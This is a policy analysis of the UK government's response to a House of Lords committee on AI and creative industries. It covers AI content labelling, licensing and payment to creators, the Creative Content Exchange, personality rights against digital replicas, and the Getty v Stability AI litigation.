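Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires certain AI outputs to carry a machine-readable mark so that software can detect them. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable and robust. Under South Korea's law, which came into force in January 2026, providers must label content that stays on a platform with a visible logo or explanatory text. For content that people can download, providers can use either a notice that people can perceive or metadata. Metadata is a weak label because a screenshot does not preserve it.

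Developers that serve these markets have to build the features anyway, so British users may receive some hidden signals even without a British law. They might not see a label, because a platform could remove the signal or not display it.

### The labelling taskforce

Ministers first promised the taskforce on 18 March, saying it would propose best practice on labelling. Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the science department, repeated the promise and the autumn date in a written answer on 20 April, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

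SCL reported on 22 May that the government had set up the taskforce, but this seems to be a mistake. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan told Parliament that day only that the government "has committed to establishing" it, and on 8 June he still used the future tense ("We will also establish"). On 27 August, the government replied to Phelan's petition that it was "taking forward work" on labelling, but did not mention the taskforce.

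In a letter of 13 October, published by the House of Commons, Dame Caroline Dinenage asked what progress ministers had made in establishing the taskforce and whether they still expected the report in the autumn. By early December there was still no public list of members or interim report. Calendar autumn lasts until 21 December, so the report is not strictly late, but it looks unlikely to arrive on time.

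At seven events that the government held alongside its consultation on children's lives online, young people most often asked for companies to be required to label AI-generated content, according to Illingworth's *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer*. The government's response to that consultation, published in August, did not mention labelling. The government prioritised other measures, including a ban on social media for under-16s.

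### Ofcom and media literacy

Media literacy is the ability to find, understand and judge information in the media. The Committee wanted platforms to teach users about labels because they are easy to misread. It also asked ministers to explain how they would work with Ofcom to hold platforms to account. An enforceable duty might, for example, require a platform to explain that a picture without a label may still be AI-generated, test whether users understood this and report the results to Ofcom.

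Judging by SCL's account, the response contained nothing so specific. The government said the Online Safety Act covers deepfakes and that it was working with Ofcom to improve public understanding of AI-generated content. Ofcom was also studying what new skills people might need.

The Online Safety Act covers only part of the problem. Narayan said in his June answer that it requires platforms to tackle the most harmful content that is illegal or harmful to children, including AI-generated content. A fake picture of a celebrity endorsing a restaurant might mislead adults without being illegal or harmful to children. Ministers had also rejected a recommendation from MPs for online safety legislation covering generative AI platforms, according to Lewis Silkin.

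The Act gives Ofcom a duty on media literacy and requires it to publish a strategy. In a Lords debate on 16 March, members heard that the organisations teaching media literacy were "fragmented, underfunded and underevaluated", according to Parallel Parliament's *Media Literacy (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2026). The government published a media literacy action plan that day. The minister said the plan would bring departments, regulators and other partners together behind shared priorities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Media Literacy (Communications and Digital Committee Report) Debate* (2026).

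According to Wiggin, the government had already rejected the Committee's proposal, made in an earlier report, to fund this work through a levy on technology companies. Platforms can therefore still decide how much to explain about AI labels. Narayan said that sometime between 2028 and 2031 the government would formally review how well the Online Safety Act was working.

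## Licensing and payment to creators

A creator who finds out which AI companies copied her work is paid for it only if one of them buys a licence and the fee reaches her. In paragraph 228 of its report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked ministers to make sure that money from AI licences reaches individual creators, and suggested exploring a right to payment that creators could not sign away. In paragraph 239, it asked ministers to create the conditions for a British licensing market instead of relying on a single marketplace, the government's Creative Content Exchange (CCE).

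Ministers said they would not intervene in the licensing market for now. They are continuing with the Creative Content Exchange (CCE). They also promised a working group on smaller creative organisations, which they were still setting up in late August.

### How AI companies pay for content

The best-known deals are direct contracts between an AI company and the owner of a large catalogue. CREATe had recorded 120 agreements worldwide by December 2025. News publishers signed 68% of those announced between March 2023 and February 2025.

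The terms of AI licensing deals are usually secret, but the UK government collected some reported prices. OpenAI pays News Corp an estimated £40 million a year, and smaller news deals bring in around £4 million a year. The academic publisher Taylor & Francis made one deal worth at least $10 million. Publishers' Licensing Services' *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* reports that speakers at the event put known revenue from AI data licensing since 2023 at $3.2 billion.

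Many of these agreements are essentially sales of access rather than copyright licences. Reema Selhi of the Design and Artists Copyright Society told the Committee that they are typically "content deals", which give a developer access to material such as images and metadata. The money goes to whoever controls the files, who may not own the copyright. Reddit, for example, barred unauthorised crawlers and then signed major deals with OpenAI and Google, although its users wrote the posts.

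The third route is a collective licence, in which rightsholders authorise a collective management organisation (CMO) to sell one licence covering all their works and share out the fees. British CMOs represented more than 600,000 rightsholders in 2024–25 and paid them over £2.5 billion, mostly for older uses such as photocopying and playing music in public. Membership is voluntary, and a collective licence normally covers only members' works. The government can authorise a CMO to license the works of non-members who have not opted out, but no such scheme is operating.

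### Creators and start-ups outside the big deals

Selhi described a survey in which 84% of artists said they would license their work for AI training if they were paid. Some might refuse a real offer, since they answered without seeing a price, but the result suggests that artists' unwillingness to license their work is not the main obstacle. Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers blamed the buyers, saying that "big tech will not come to the table".

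Microsoft told the Committee that high-performing models train on the equivalent of tens of billions of news articles. It also said that nobody actively manages most copyright material, so developers struggle to find the owners.

The number of works used in training also limits what each creator could earn. If a developer spent £100 million on licences for 20 billion articles, it would pay half a penny for each. A reporter who had written 3,000 of them would receive £15, before the collective management organisation (CMO) deducted its costs. Works that a developer specifically wants are worth far more. HarperCollins reportedly offered authors a deal worth $5,000 per book for AI training, split equally between author and publisher. Licensing could therefore become a useful source of income for authors whose books are in demand, but it is unlikely to make up for the commissions that many illustrators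 and photographers say they have lost.

Small developers also have trouble buying licences. techUK said that they cannot meet the demands of large content owners, while large developers often overlook owners with less to sell. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition said some smaller rightsholders had also turned start-ups down because they were "holding out" for deals with the makers of large language models.

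British AI companies are more likely to succeed with specialised models than with general-purpose ones. The Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre saw an opportunity in licensing high-quality material for such models. Developers of specialised models need less material but care more about its quality, so they may be better customers for British creators than the largest AI companies, if someone offers them a licence they can afford.

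Collective licensing could help both groups, and techUK accepted that it "may have a role". The BPI, which represents record companies, told the UK government that collective licences for recordings earn only a fraction of what direct deals do. That is a good reason for a large record label to stay out, but not for a songwriter who won't be offered a direct deal. Meta warned that pressure to engage in collective licensing would make Britain "highly unattractive for AI developers".

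### The Copyright Licensing Agency's licence

The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), a collective management organisation for published text, has been developing a collective licence for training generative AI. It works with Publishers' Licensing Services, which represents publishers, and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which represents authors. The CLA already offers a licence for commercial text and data mining. Since May 2025 its new and renewed workplace licences have also let staff use published material in prompts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* (2025).

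The Copyright Licensing Agency promised its generative AI training licence for the third quarter of 2025 (*CLA announces development of Generative AI Training Licence*), but later moved the date to 2026 (*CLA's response to UK copyright and AI consultation findings*).

In March 2026 Publishers' Licensing Services began asking publishers to opt in to the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) licence for AI training and choose which works to include. Tobitt (2026), in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*, reported that the CLA had built an online store of content and was in early talks with AI companies. In *AI training licensing for businesses*, the CLA called this the launch of the world's first voluntary collective licence for generative AI training. But eight days after Tobitt's article, the UK government wrote that the licence was still in development.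 The scheme had probably opened to publishers before AI companies could buy anything from it, which would make both statements correct.

The Copyright Licensing Agency now advertises the licence to businesses in its *AI solution* for training, fine-tuning and retrieval, with protection against legal claims. By early December, there was no public sign that any AI developer had bought it. Publishers' Licensing Services said in the autumn that publishing could show collective licensing was "already a workable, scalable model", but this will be difficult to show without a customer.

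Tom West, who runs Publishers' Licensing Services, told Tobitt he expects the large AI companies to buy licences because publishers are blocking more crawlers, lawsuits are making unlicensed copying riskier, and developers need reliable human writing. The first two reasons depend on blocking tools continuing to work and courts siding with rightsholders. West also thought the scheme could offer niche material that developers would struggle to gather from many owners, which seems the most promising part of the plan.

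The licence covers only text, so the Bristol photographer could not use it to sell her pictures. A developer might also need more than one licence for text, because another licensing body, NLA Media Access, is considering a separate scheme.

### A right to payment that creators cannot sign away

Directors UK and the British Equity Collecting Society (BECS), the collective management organisations for directors and audiovisual performers, told the Committee that film and television contracts often assign all exclusive rights to the producer or distributor. That company can then license a film for AI training without sharing the fee with the director or performers.

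The Society of Authors said publishers had included some authors in AI deals without telling them who would use their books or how. It argued that the right to license books for AI training is new and belongs to the author unless a contract clearly says otherwise, and that a publisher should take only about as much of the fee as an agent would. If that meant 15%, an author would get $4,250 from a $5,000 fee, compared with $2,500 under HarperCollins's equal split.

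Directors UK and BECS proposed an *unwaivable right to equitable remuneration*, meaning a right to fair payment that no contract can remove. British law has something similar for music. When a broadcaster plays a recording, the performers are entitled to a payment from the recording's owner, although they cannot stop the broadcast. The proposal for AI would work like this:

1. A director and actors assign their exclusive rights to a production company, as they do now.
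2. The company licenses the film to an AI developer for training.
3. The developer owes the director and actors a separate payment, whatever their contracts with the company say.
4. A CMO must collect the payment and share it out. The director and actors cannot negotiate their own rates.

In a hypothetical case, a production company licenses a drama series to an AI developer for £100,000. The director and nine actors who made the series have no contractual share of AI income. The example assumes that Parliament has created the new right and that the collective management organisation (CMO) has set the payment at £20,000, of which it keeps a tenth for its costs.

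| | Without the right | With the right, if the developer pays extra | With the right, if the developer will spend only £100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | £100,000 | £120,000 | £100,000 |
| Production company receives | £100,000 | £100,000 | £80,000 |
| CMO keeps | £0 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Director and nine actors receive | £0 | £18,000, or £1,800 each if they share equally | £18,000, or £1,800 each if they share equally |

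The creators receive the same amount in the last two columns, but the developer bears the cost in one and the production company in the other. Bargaining between the two would determine which column is more accurate. If the developer decided not to buy the series because of the extra cost, nobody would be paid.

The best argument for a right to equitable remuneration is that many performers signed their contracts before anyone could have trained a generative model on their work, so better advice or a tougher agent cannot help them now. New actors are also in a poor position to refuse a studio's standard terms. The Musicians' Union and CREATe suggested such remuneration to the government's consultation too.

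The right would raise several difficulties. Somebody would have to set the rate, perhaps the Copyright Tribunal, which already settles disputes over collective licences. A star who could have negotiated £10,000 for herself would have to accept what the CMO pays everyone. When fees are spread over billions of works, the CMO might spend more on finding each creator than it owed them. The right would also do little about unlicensed training, because a CMO cannot collect from a developer if it does not know what the developer used.

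More worryingly, a payment right could replace creators' right to refuse the use of their work. The Committee wanted payment in addition to permission, but a future government could argue that payment made permission unnecessary. India's proposal, which the UK government is monitoring, would pay creators without giving them a right to refuse.

The case is strongest for performers and directors, who usually give up their exclusive rights and have no other claim on the fee. It is weaker for freelance photographers, who often keep their copyright and mainly need a buyer. Parliament could limit the right to people who had assigned their rights to a producer or label, which would also make it cheaper to administer. The Committee did not go into this detail and asked ministers only to explore the idea. It also asked ministers to find out whether CMOs had enough resources to develop new schemes,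 and to help any that did not.

### The Creative Content Exchange

The government announced the Creative Content Exchange (CCE) in June 2025 as a "trusted marketplace" for buying, selling and licensing digitised cultural and creative material, including for AI training. The public research funder UKRI pays for it and the culture department sponsors it. Twycross, a minister, told the Lords that the pilot was meant "to test the need for a new marketplace" (Twycross, 2025, *Arts*).

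The pilot began in January 2026, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance* (2026) announced it. Twelve institutions are taking part, including the Natural History Museum, the National Archives, the Victoria and Albert Museum, Kew Gardens and the National Library of Scotland, according to the Museums Association's *Museums to take part in AI marketplace pilot* (2026). They will test what the government calls "a range of commercial models for licensing", which could include a single fee for a whole collection, a subscription or a charge for each use of an item. Twycross (2026), in *Arts*, confirmed that the terms and prices were still undecided in late April.

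The exchange appeals to museums because it could bring in income from collections that are expensive to digitise. Richard Deverell, Kew's director, hoped that commercial models would help pay for research on biodiversity loss. Meta also welcomed the exchange, as long as it was flexible and voluntary. The Independent Society of Musicians thought it could be useful national infrastructure, but only with strict conditions such as audits and the involvement of collective management organisations (CMOs).

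Ed Newton-Rex of Fairly Trained called the exchange "a solution in search of a problem and a total waste of time". He feared that ministers would one day let AI companies train on whatever they liked, and would cite the exchange as proof that they supported licensing. There is no sign that ministers are planning this, and they had said before the pilot began that they no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out. But he is right that the exchange could easily coexist with a broad exception, because developers would still pay museums for high-resolution scans and catalogue data they could not get otherwise. Ministers would therefore learn very little from a successful exchange about whether creators whose work is freely visible online were being paid.

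The pilot is an even weaker test for living creators because much of what these museums and archives hold is old enough to be out of copyright. A developer buying scans of Victorian plant drawings from Kew would mostly be paying for access, as in Selhi's "content deals".

The government had aimed to open a working platform by summer 2026. On 23 July, a team based at the Natural History Museum was still developing the platform with "a growing cohort" of organisations, according to UKRI's *Creative Content Exchange*. There was no public sign of a launch by early December.

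Meanwhile, AI crawlers visit cultural websites without paying. A white paper warned in November that industrial-scale bot activity was imposing substantial costs on cultural institutions, according to the Museums Association's *Sector warned of ‘acute threat’ posed by AI scraping bots* (2026). An exchange will struggle to charge for anything bots can already collect free from a museum's own website.

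Private companies are also building marketplaces. Microsoft's *Building toward a sustainable content economy for the agentic web* describes one in which publishers set licensing terms and AI companies pay according to the value the content delivers. The CCE may be most useful for public collections and small sellers that a commercial marketplace would ignore. According to UKFT's *Have your say* (2026), the culture department commissioned a survey, open until 6 April, on how willing and able rightsholders are to license their work for AI. One aim was to help design the CCE.

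### Whether the market can grow while the law is undecided

Licensing will probably keep growing, as the government expects, for paywalled archives, specialised datasets and up-to-date news, because developers need the owner's cooperation to get them. A copyright exception limited to lawfully accessible works would not change that. Roxanne Carter of Google told the Committee that a market was developing for archives and specialised datasets.

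The unsettled law matters much more for content on the open web, which Google does not think it should have to license. A developer that can already copy a photograph from a public page would be paying only for permission, and so has the most to gain by waiting for a copyright exception. Most of the headline deals are for content that developers could not otherwise get, so the growth in these deals does not show that the uncertainty is harmless.

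techUK and Google argued that an exception would increase licensing, by making clear when a developer needs a licence and by bringing more training to Britain. The Committee was not persuaded, and noted that techUK's own examples were of paywalled and archived content. Clearer rules could save some negotiating costs, but it is hard to see why a company would buy more permissions after Parliament had reduced the number it needed.

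Legal uncertainty can also lead developers to pay. The music generator Udio made licensing agreements with Universal and Warner after legal disputes with them, presumably in part because it might have lost in court. But Publishers' Licensing Services noted that a US court found Anthropic's training on lawfully acquired books to be fair use, while treating its pirated copies as a separate matter. If other American courts agree, a developer there could buy one copy of a novel at the shop price and train on it without a licence.

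A British decision matters most to companies that adapt models in Britain, which are also the likeliest customers for affordable collective licences.

### The government's answer and the working group

UK Music, PRS for Music and techUK told the UK government that licensing should remain a commercial matter. The Committee wanted ministers to create the right conditions for licensing, chiefly by requiring developers to disclose their training data and by ruling out a copyright exception, but did not ask them to set prices or run the market. Lisa Nandy had reported that the government's own technical working groups also wanted it to focus on "issues like transparency" and not intervene too much in deals. In May ministers accepted the advice to stay out of deals, but did not commit to requiring disclosure or ruling out an exception.

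In March the government said there was not enough evidence to justify intervention. This is reasonable up to a point, but evidence is scarce largely because the contracts are secret. The government promised to learn what it could from past deals while respecting their confidentiality. It could also ask collective management organisations, unions and publishers for anonymous figures on how much AI income reaches creators. These would show whether the problem in paragraph 228 is widespread without revealing anyone's contract.

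The government acknowledged in its response that individual and smaller rightsholders might need more support, according to Slaughter and May. Its AI Adoption Plan also mentions considering whether smaller organisations need more help with licensing, according to the British Copyright Council. In its August reply to Phelan's petition, the government said it was still "establishing" the working group it had promised in March. By early December there was no public list of the group's members or record of a meeting.

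In March, the UK government described the group's task as exploring whether the government has a role in supporting "their ability to license their content". This suits a small publisher or picture agency that owns its catalogue but cannot find a buyer. The description does not require the group to consider the different problem of an actor whose studio has already sold the licence.

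## Imitation of a person's voice, face or style

Copyright would probably not help an actor if an AI-generated copy of her appeared in someone else's film, even if she had kept every right in her own films. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee otherwise defended existing copyright law, but thought Parliament might need to legislate on this. In paragraph 84, it asked for new legal protection against digital replicas made without consent and against AI output "in the style of" a particular artist. It wanted creators and performers to have "clear, enforceable control over the commercial exploitation of their identity", with safeguards for freedom of expression and other legitimate uses.

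A digital replica imitates a particular person, while a picture "in the style of" an artist imitates how the artist works and need not show the artist. Ministers largely agreed with the Committee about replicas and promised a consultation in the summer of 2026, but it had not opened by early December. They made no specific promises about style.

### Why copyright does not help

In the March report, the UK government explained that copyright in a recorded song covers the recording, the lyrics and the music, but not the singer's voice. In April 2023, somebody released "Heart On My Sleeve", a track with AI-generated vocals that imitated Drake and The Weeknd. It had more than 9 million views and streams before it was removed. A track like this can be an entirely new song that contains no part of an existing recording.

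Even when a replica reproduces part of an existing work, the person it imitates often has no copyright claim. Copyright in a sound recording first belongs to its producer, and copyright in a photograph first belongs to the photographer. Hayleigh Bosher told the Committee that victims of deepfakes therefore cannot sue for copyright infringement unless they own the relevant rights.

### One cloned voice under existing law

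People in the UK have no general right over their own image or voice. *AI, deepfakes and the protection of personality rights*, by the law firm Harbottle & Lewis, describes "a patchwork of existing civil rights" that may apply instead.

Suppose a folk singer has made two albums for a small label and usually plays to about 300 people. A British tea company runs her albums through a voice-cloning tool and uses the cloned voice for a new jingle in an advertisement. The company does not name her, but some of her fans recognise the voice and assume she agreed to its use.

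| Law | What the claimant has to show | How the singer would probably fare |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | The company copied a substantial part of a work she owns | Badly. The jingle is new, and only the label could sue over the copying of its recordings |
| Performers' rights | The company used a recording of her performance without consent | Badly on the jingle, which contains no recording of her. She might have a claim over the copying of her albums, unless she transferred that right to the label |
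| Trade marks | The company used something confusingly similar to a mark she registered | Badly. She cannot register her voice as such, and a registered clip of one phrase might not cover different words |
| Passing off | She has goodwill or a reputation, the advertisement misleads customers, and this damages her | Uncertain. A star would have a much better chance |
| Data protection | The company used her personal data unlawfully | Perhaps her best claim on paper, but difficult to enforce |
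| Defamation | The advertisement conveys something false that seriously harms her reputation | Badly, unless the product is something she is known for opposing |

Passing off is a rule against businesses misrepresenting their goods or services as somebody else's, and it suits advertising better than most other rules that might apply. In 2002 the racing driver Eddie Irvine won a claim against the radio station Talksport, which had altered a photograph of him so that he seemed to endorse the station. A famous singer could argue that a cloned voice is also a false endorsement, but British courts have not yet tested this. An advertiser might also avoid liability by captioning the voice as AI-generated. The UK government says it is unclear whether a labelled replica would count as a misrepresentation. The labels that the Committee wanted for other reasons could therefore weaken the singer's case.

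Data protection law applies whether or not a singer is famous. A recording from which people can identify her is personal data, so a company needs a lawful basis for feeding it into a voice-cloning tool. To enforce this, she would have to either persuade the Information Commissioner's Office to act or pay for her own court case. Equity, the performers' union, told the government that the law "is not being properly enforced through the courts". BECS, the collecting society for audiovisual performers, said the regulator needed adequate resources.

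The singer would not be much better off if the company had falsely credited her. Authors and film directors have a specific right to object when someone falsely names them as the creator of a work, but performers do not.

John Enser, a media lawyer at the firm CMS, took a similar view of the law on actors. According to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026), he said that performers have "no direct protections" against replicas, but that anyone who makes a deepfake from an actor's voice has probably infringed somebody's rights, possibly a film studio's.

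Film and television producers and technology companies generally told the UK government that existing law gives people enough control if it is properly enforced. That may be true for a star with a lawyer and a valuable name, but even stars have trouble preventing unauthorised imitations. The record labels Warner and Sony reported several thousand unauthorised voice clones of their artists on streaming services in recent years, and said requests to remove them had mixed success. The actor Stephen Fry found that someone had used AI to recreate his voice for a documentary without his permission.

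The Committee's conclusion that performers lack an adequate basis to challenge replicas therefore looks right, especially for performers who are not famous.

### Why style is harder to protect

The Committee treated style and identity together, as things that AI can imitate without copying any particular work. It heard that "in the style of" outputs were one of the most acute harms from generative AI, because they take commissions away from artists and make a distinctive style less valuable.

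But a right over style would restrict far more people than a right over a voice. Artists learn by imitating one another, and a genre is largely a set of methods that many artists share. Suppose the Bristol photographer is known for long exposures of bridges at dawn. If she owned that style, she could stop a student from photographing the Clifton Suspension Bridge in the same way. An older photographer might claim that she had taken the style from him. A court would have to decide what the style consists of, who had it first and how similar a work must be to infringe it. These questions are much easier to answer for a clone of her voice, because a cloned voice is normally that of one identifiable person.

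Andres Guadamuz told the Committee that protecting style would come close to granting "monopolies over artistic techniques and conventions" and would discourage the creativity copyright is supposed to promote. The Committee quoted this objection but did not answer it directly. It limited its request to the commercial exploitation of identity, asked for safeguards for free expression, and referred in its summary to "harmful" outputs. It did not say how a court would distinguish a harmful imitation from an ordinary one.

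The best argument for treating AI differently from human imitators is scale. A person has to learn the skill and can make only a limited number of pictures. The Association of Photographers told the UK government that someone using an "in the style of" prompt can "generate hundreds of mimicked references" and exploit them commercially. This serious difference is a reason to regulate what companies do with AI, which Parliament could do without letting anyone own a style.

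A narrower option would be to stop companies from using a living artist's name to sell AI imitations without permission. The start-up could then not advertise a button for making pictures "in the style of" the photographer. Customers could still describe misty bridges in their own words, so she would probably lose some commissions. An image generator usually imitates an artist well because it has trained on her pictures, so a firm requirement to license copyright works for training would also give her some control over imitation, even without a right over style.

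Some members of the government's technical working group wanted a new right to cover material in the style of well-known creators, while others thought style raised different legal questions from deepfakes. The second group was probably right, because a law on digital replicas would be easier to draft and defend if it left style out.

### Who should have the right

A right only for performers would not help a teacher whose face appears in a fake video. Bosher pointed out that many American states give people rights over the commercial use of their name, likeness or voice, but that these laws typically focus on celebrities and advertising. The US Copyright Office has called for a federal law that covers everyone.

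The Committee described two protections that Denmark has proposed. The first would let anyone object if somebody made a realistic digital imitation of their face, body or voice available to the public without consent. The second would specifically protect performing artists against imitations of their performances.

Equity wants something similar in Britain. Under its proposal, according to Inquisitr, everyone could object to unauthorised replicas and false attribution, and professional performers would also have a property right that let them license their likeness for agreed uses and periods. This division is sensible because the teacher wants the video taken down, whereas an actor may want to sell the use of her face on her own terms.

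Alina Trapova told the Committee that new protection against deepfakes should not be presented as "a licensing opportunity or another stream of revenue". She thought it should have its own legislation, outside copyright. Her approach would suit the teacher, but it might leave the folk singer with less bargaining power if a company offered to pay for a clone.

The effect of any new law would also depend on how it defines a replica. *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, by the MP Chi Onwurah, describes a bill she planned to introduce on 9 September that would ban anyone from creating a "digital twin" of a person without explicit consent. Her provisional definition covers simulations of a person's thinking as well as their appearance, and she also has in mind the profiles that platforms build to predict behaviour and target advertising. A ban that wide would go far beyond the Committee's request and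 could affect much of the online advertising industry.

A narrow definition also causes problems. In 2024, OpenAI released a chatbot voice called Sky that sounded a lot like the actor Scarlett Johansson, who had turned down the company's request to use her voice. OpenAI withdrew Sky after hearing from her lawyers, according to The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026). The company said it had recorded a different actress. If a replica law applied only to clones made from a person's own recordings, companies could avoid it by hiring someone who sounds similar. But a law that covered every close resemblance might stop that second actress from licensing her own natural voice. Parliament could address this by making the legal test whether the company meant people to think of Johansson.

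### Whether people could sell the right, and what happens after death

Some performers told the UK government that they wanted control over their voice and likeness that they could not sign away, but organisations that represent performers commercially often said that any new right should be transferable.

Performers often sign away their existing rights in standard contracts, and they could sign away a new right over their voice in the same way. If the folk singer could transfer such a right, her label might ask for it in her first contract, when she had little power to refuse. The label could then license a clone of her voice to the tea company.

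BECS proposed a compromise taken from the approach emerging in the United States. People could earn money by licensing their replica rights, but could not assign them outright. This seems the best option, as long as Parliament also limits the length and scope of licences, because a permanent licence for all uses would have nearly the same effect as a sale.

BECS also wanted audiovisual performers to have moral rights they could not waive, ideally through the Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances, which Britain signed in 2013 but has not ratified. The treaty lets performers object to damaging distortions of their recorded performances. It could help an actor if a studio used AI to change her lines in an existing film, but probably not if a company generated a completely new performance.

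Families may want control over replicas after a performer dies, especially now that studios can put dead actors into new films. The Danish proposal would protect people for 50 years after death, and the 2025 version of the main US bill would do so for up to 70 years. Onwurah instead suggested exempting replicas of people who have died. A long term of protection would help heirs refuse a tasteless advertisement, but it could also let them block an unflattering film about a politician. Protection that is shorter and covers only commercial uses would reduce that risk.

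### What the law should still allow

The Motion Picture Association, which represents American studios, warned the UK government that even a carefully limited law could discourage storytelling and parody. Anthropic asked for rules that "avoid overbreadth that impedes new creativity and expression". The Committee also cited academics who feared that a broad personality right could inhibit biographies, historical works and news reporting.

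These are good reasons to write clear exemptions. The Danish bill exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, or criticism of power or society, unless they are misinformation likely to cause serious harm to others' rights or essential interests. Under such a rule, the tea advertisement would be unlawful without the singer's consent. A comedian could probably use a clone of the tea company's chief executive to mock its treatment of workers. A fake confession in the executive's voice, meant to crash the company's share price, would probably not be exempt.

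A funny advertisement would be a harder case, because it could be both a parody and an unauthorised endorsement. Because of the word "mainly", a court would have to decide such cases.

Some respondents also argued that a user who makes an unauthorised replica with an AI tool should be liable, not the tool's developer. This is fair to a developer whose general-purpose tool has many lawful uses. But it would do little for the folk singer if the user were anonymous, so a right might not achieve much unless platforms also had some duty to remove replicas.

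### Progress in Denmark and the United States

In March, the UK government still described the Danish provisions as proposals. The Netherlands was proposing a right for the general public too. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands already had image rights in their copyright laws. However, European personality rights tend to concern privacy and dignity more than money.

The United States has no federal right of this kind. Tennessee extended its state law to AI-generated imitations in March 2024 through the ELVIS Act. The main federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would let individuals control the use of their voice and likeness in digital replicas. In November 2026, Bryan Lourd, the head of the talent agency CAA, was still urging Congress to pass it, according to Inquisitr.

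Google and BECS cited the NO FAKES Act to the Committee as a possible model, and record labels supported it in the British consultation. Google called unauthorised replicas one of the "most pressing concerns" about intellectual property and generative AI. Technology companies and performers agree on little else in the copyright dispute, so ministers have a better chance of finding a widely acceptable reform on replicas than on AI training.

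### The government's answer

The government came closer to the Committee on imitation than on any other issue. In the March report, it accepted that existing protections do not give most people meaningful control over their image or voice, and said it would consider "whether a new personality right may be appropriate". The Committee had emphasised commercial harms, and the government also considered fraud, sexual abuse and damage to ordinary people's reputations. The government had already strengthened the criminal law on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

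Slaughter and May describe the government and the Lords Committee as broadly aligned on digital replicas. SCL reports that in its response the government agreed the law was outdated and planned to look at how other countries are creating rights against unauthorised likenesses. However, the Committee had asked ministers to introduce protections, and ministers promised only to consult. According to Walker Morris' *Creative Industries under threat* (2026), the consultation is meant to address the harms while leaving room for legitimate AI innovation.

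Consulting first is easier to defend on replicas than in the dispute over disclosure. The 2024 consultation included only two general questions about replicas, and respondents did not agree on what a new right should cover, whether people could transfer it or who would be liable. The British Copyright Council wanted careful analysis of how any change would affect existing agreements between producers and performers. Creative UK thought the government should first research the effect of replicas on creators.

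In March, the UK government noted authors' and visual artists' worries about imitation of their style but proposed no measure to address them. Slaughter and May, Wiggin and Walker Morris describe a consultation on replicas in their accounts of the government's response to the Lords report, but mention no commitment on style. The response seems to leave the half of paragraph 84 about style largely unanswered.

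### The delayed consultation

In a written statement on 18 March, UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), ministers first promised to open the consultation in the summer. They repeated that date in May, but the consultation did not open that summer, and MPs were still asking for a date on 13 October.

On 30 November, Equity published an open letter asking Lisa Nandy for personality rights. More than 5,000 of its members signed it, including Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Judi Dench and Stephen Fry. The letter stated that "there are no protections in place" against lifelike replicas. This is close to the truth for most performers, but it is an exaggeration, since fake intimate images are already illegal and a star might win a passing off claim. Nandy's department said the consultation would begin before the end of the year, according to Inquisitr. A few days later, Bosher launched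 a petition for personality rights, as Noizii's *UK Petition Launched for Personality Rights Protection* (2026) reported.

If the consultation opens in December and lasts ten weeks, as the 2024 one did, it will close in February or March 2027. Ministers would then have to analyse the answers and find time in Parliament for a bill.

Performers have also tried to protect themselves through contracts. In 2025, British actors voted overwhelmingly to refuse digital scans on set. In November 2026, Equity's members were voting on an agreement with Pact, the producers' trade body, that included protections on digital replicas. Equity had failed to get producers to promise to delete replicas. An agreement like this can help an actor whom a studio has scanned, but it binds only the producers it covers. It would not help the folk singer against a tea company she had never worked for.

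## Models trained abroad and publicly funded British models

Because the largest developers train their models abroad, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made two further requests. In paragraph 127, it asked the government to consider how public procurement and regulation could bring developers operating in the UK under British transparency rules, without driving training abroad or delaying the release of new models. In paragraph 135, it asked for transparency in the government's own programme for *sovereign AI*, meaning AI that Britain can control or influence. It also asked ministers to make clear that rightsholders would be paid if no copyright exception covered the use of their work.

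Ministers launched a £500 million fund for British AI companies in April 2026, but their announcement mentioned no copyright or transparency conditions. Published accounts of the government's response describe no commitment on either request.

### Why British copyright stops at the border

Copyright is territorial, so if a Californian developer downloads the Bristol photographer's pictures to a server in Oregon and trains a model there, American law determines whether it needed her permission. This is true even though she lives in Britain, and even if the developer later sells the model to British customers.

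British law applies again if, for example, the model produces a copy of her picture for a user in Britain, or somebody imports an unlawful copy made abroad into Britain. Getty Images made both of these claims, as well as one about training, in its case against Stability AI.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty accused Stability of using millions of images from its website to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The High Court gave judgment on 4 November 2025.

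| Getty's claim | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Stability copied Getty's pictures in the UK during training | Getty dropped it for lack of evidence that training took place in the UK |
| Stable Diffusion's output reproduced Getty's pictures | Getty dropped it after Stability blocked the relevant prompts |
| Stability infringed Getty's database right | It fell away along with the training claim |
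| Stability imported and distributed an "infringing copy", namely the model | Getty lost and has appealed |
| Some generated images carried Getty's watermarks, infringing its trade marks | Getty won in part, on older versions of the model |

Getty pursued its claims about training as far as closing submissions before abandoning them, "at vast expense", Mrs Justice Joanna Smith said in her ruling of 16 December in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2025). She dismissed the claims, but had the order record that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest the court had ruled on training. Getty is still suing in the United States, where it has moved its case from Delaware to California, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve.

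The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes from the case that companies can train models abroad and "UK copyright law will not reach them". This is true of the training itself, but the appeal could still bring some of the resulting models under UK law.

The appeal is about sections 22 and 23 of the Act, which make it unlawful to import or deal in an "article" that you know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that the term includes an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. A pirated novel printed overseas is one example. Getty argued that the model's weights were also an infringing copy, because training the model in Britain would have infringed its copyright.

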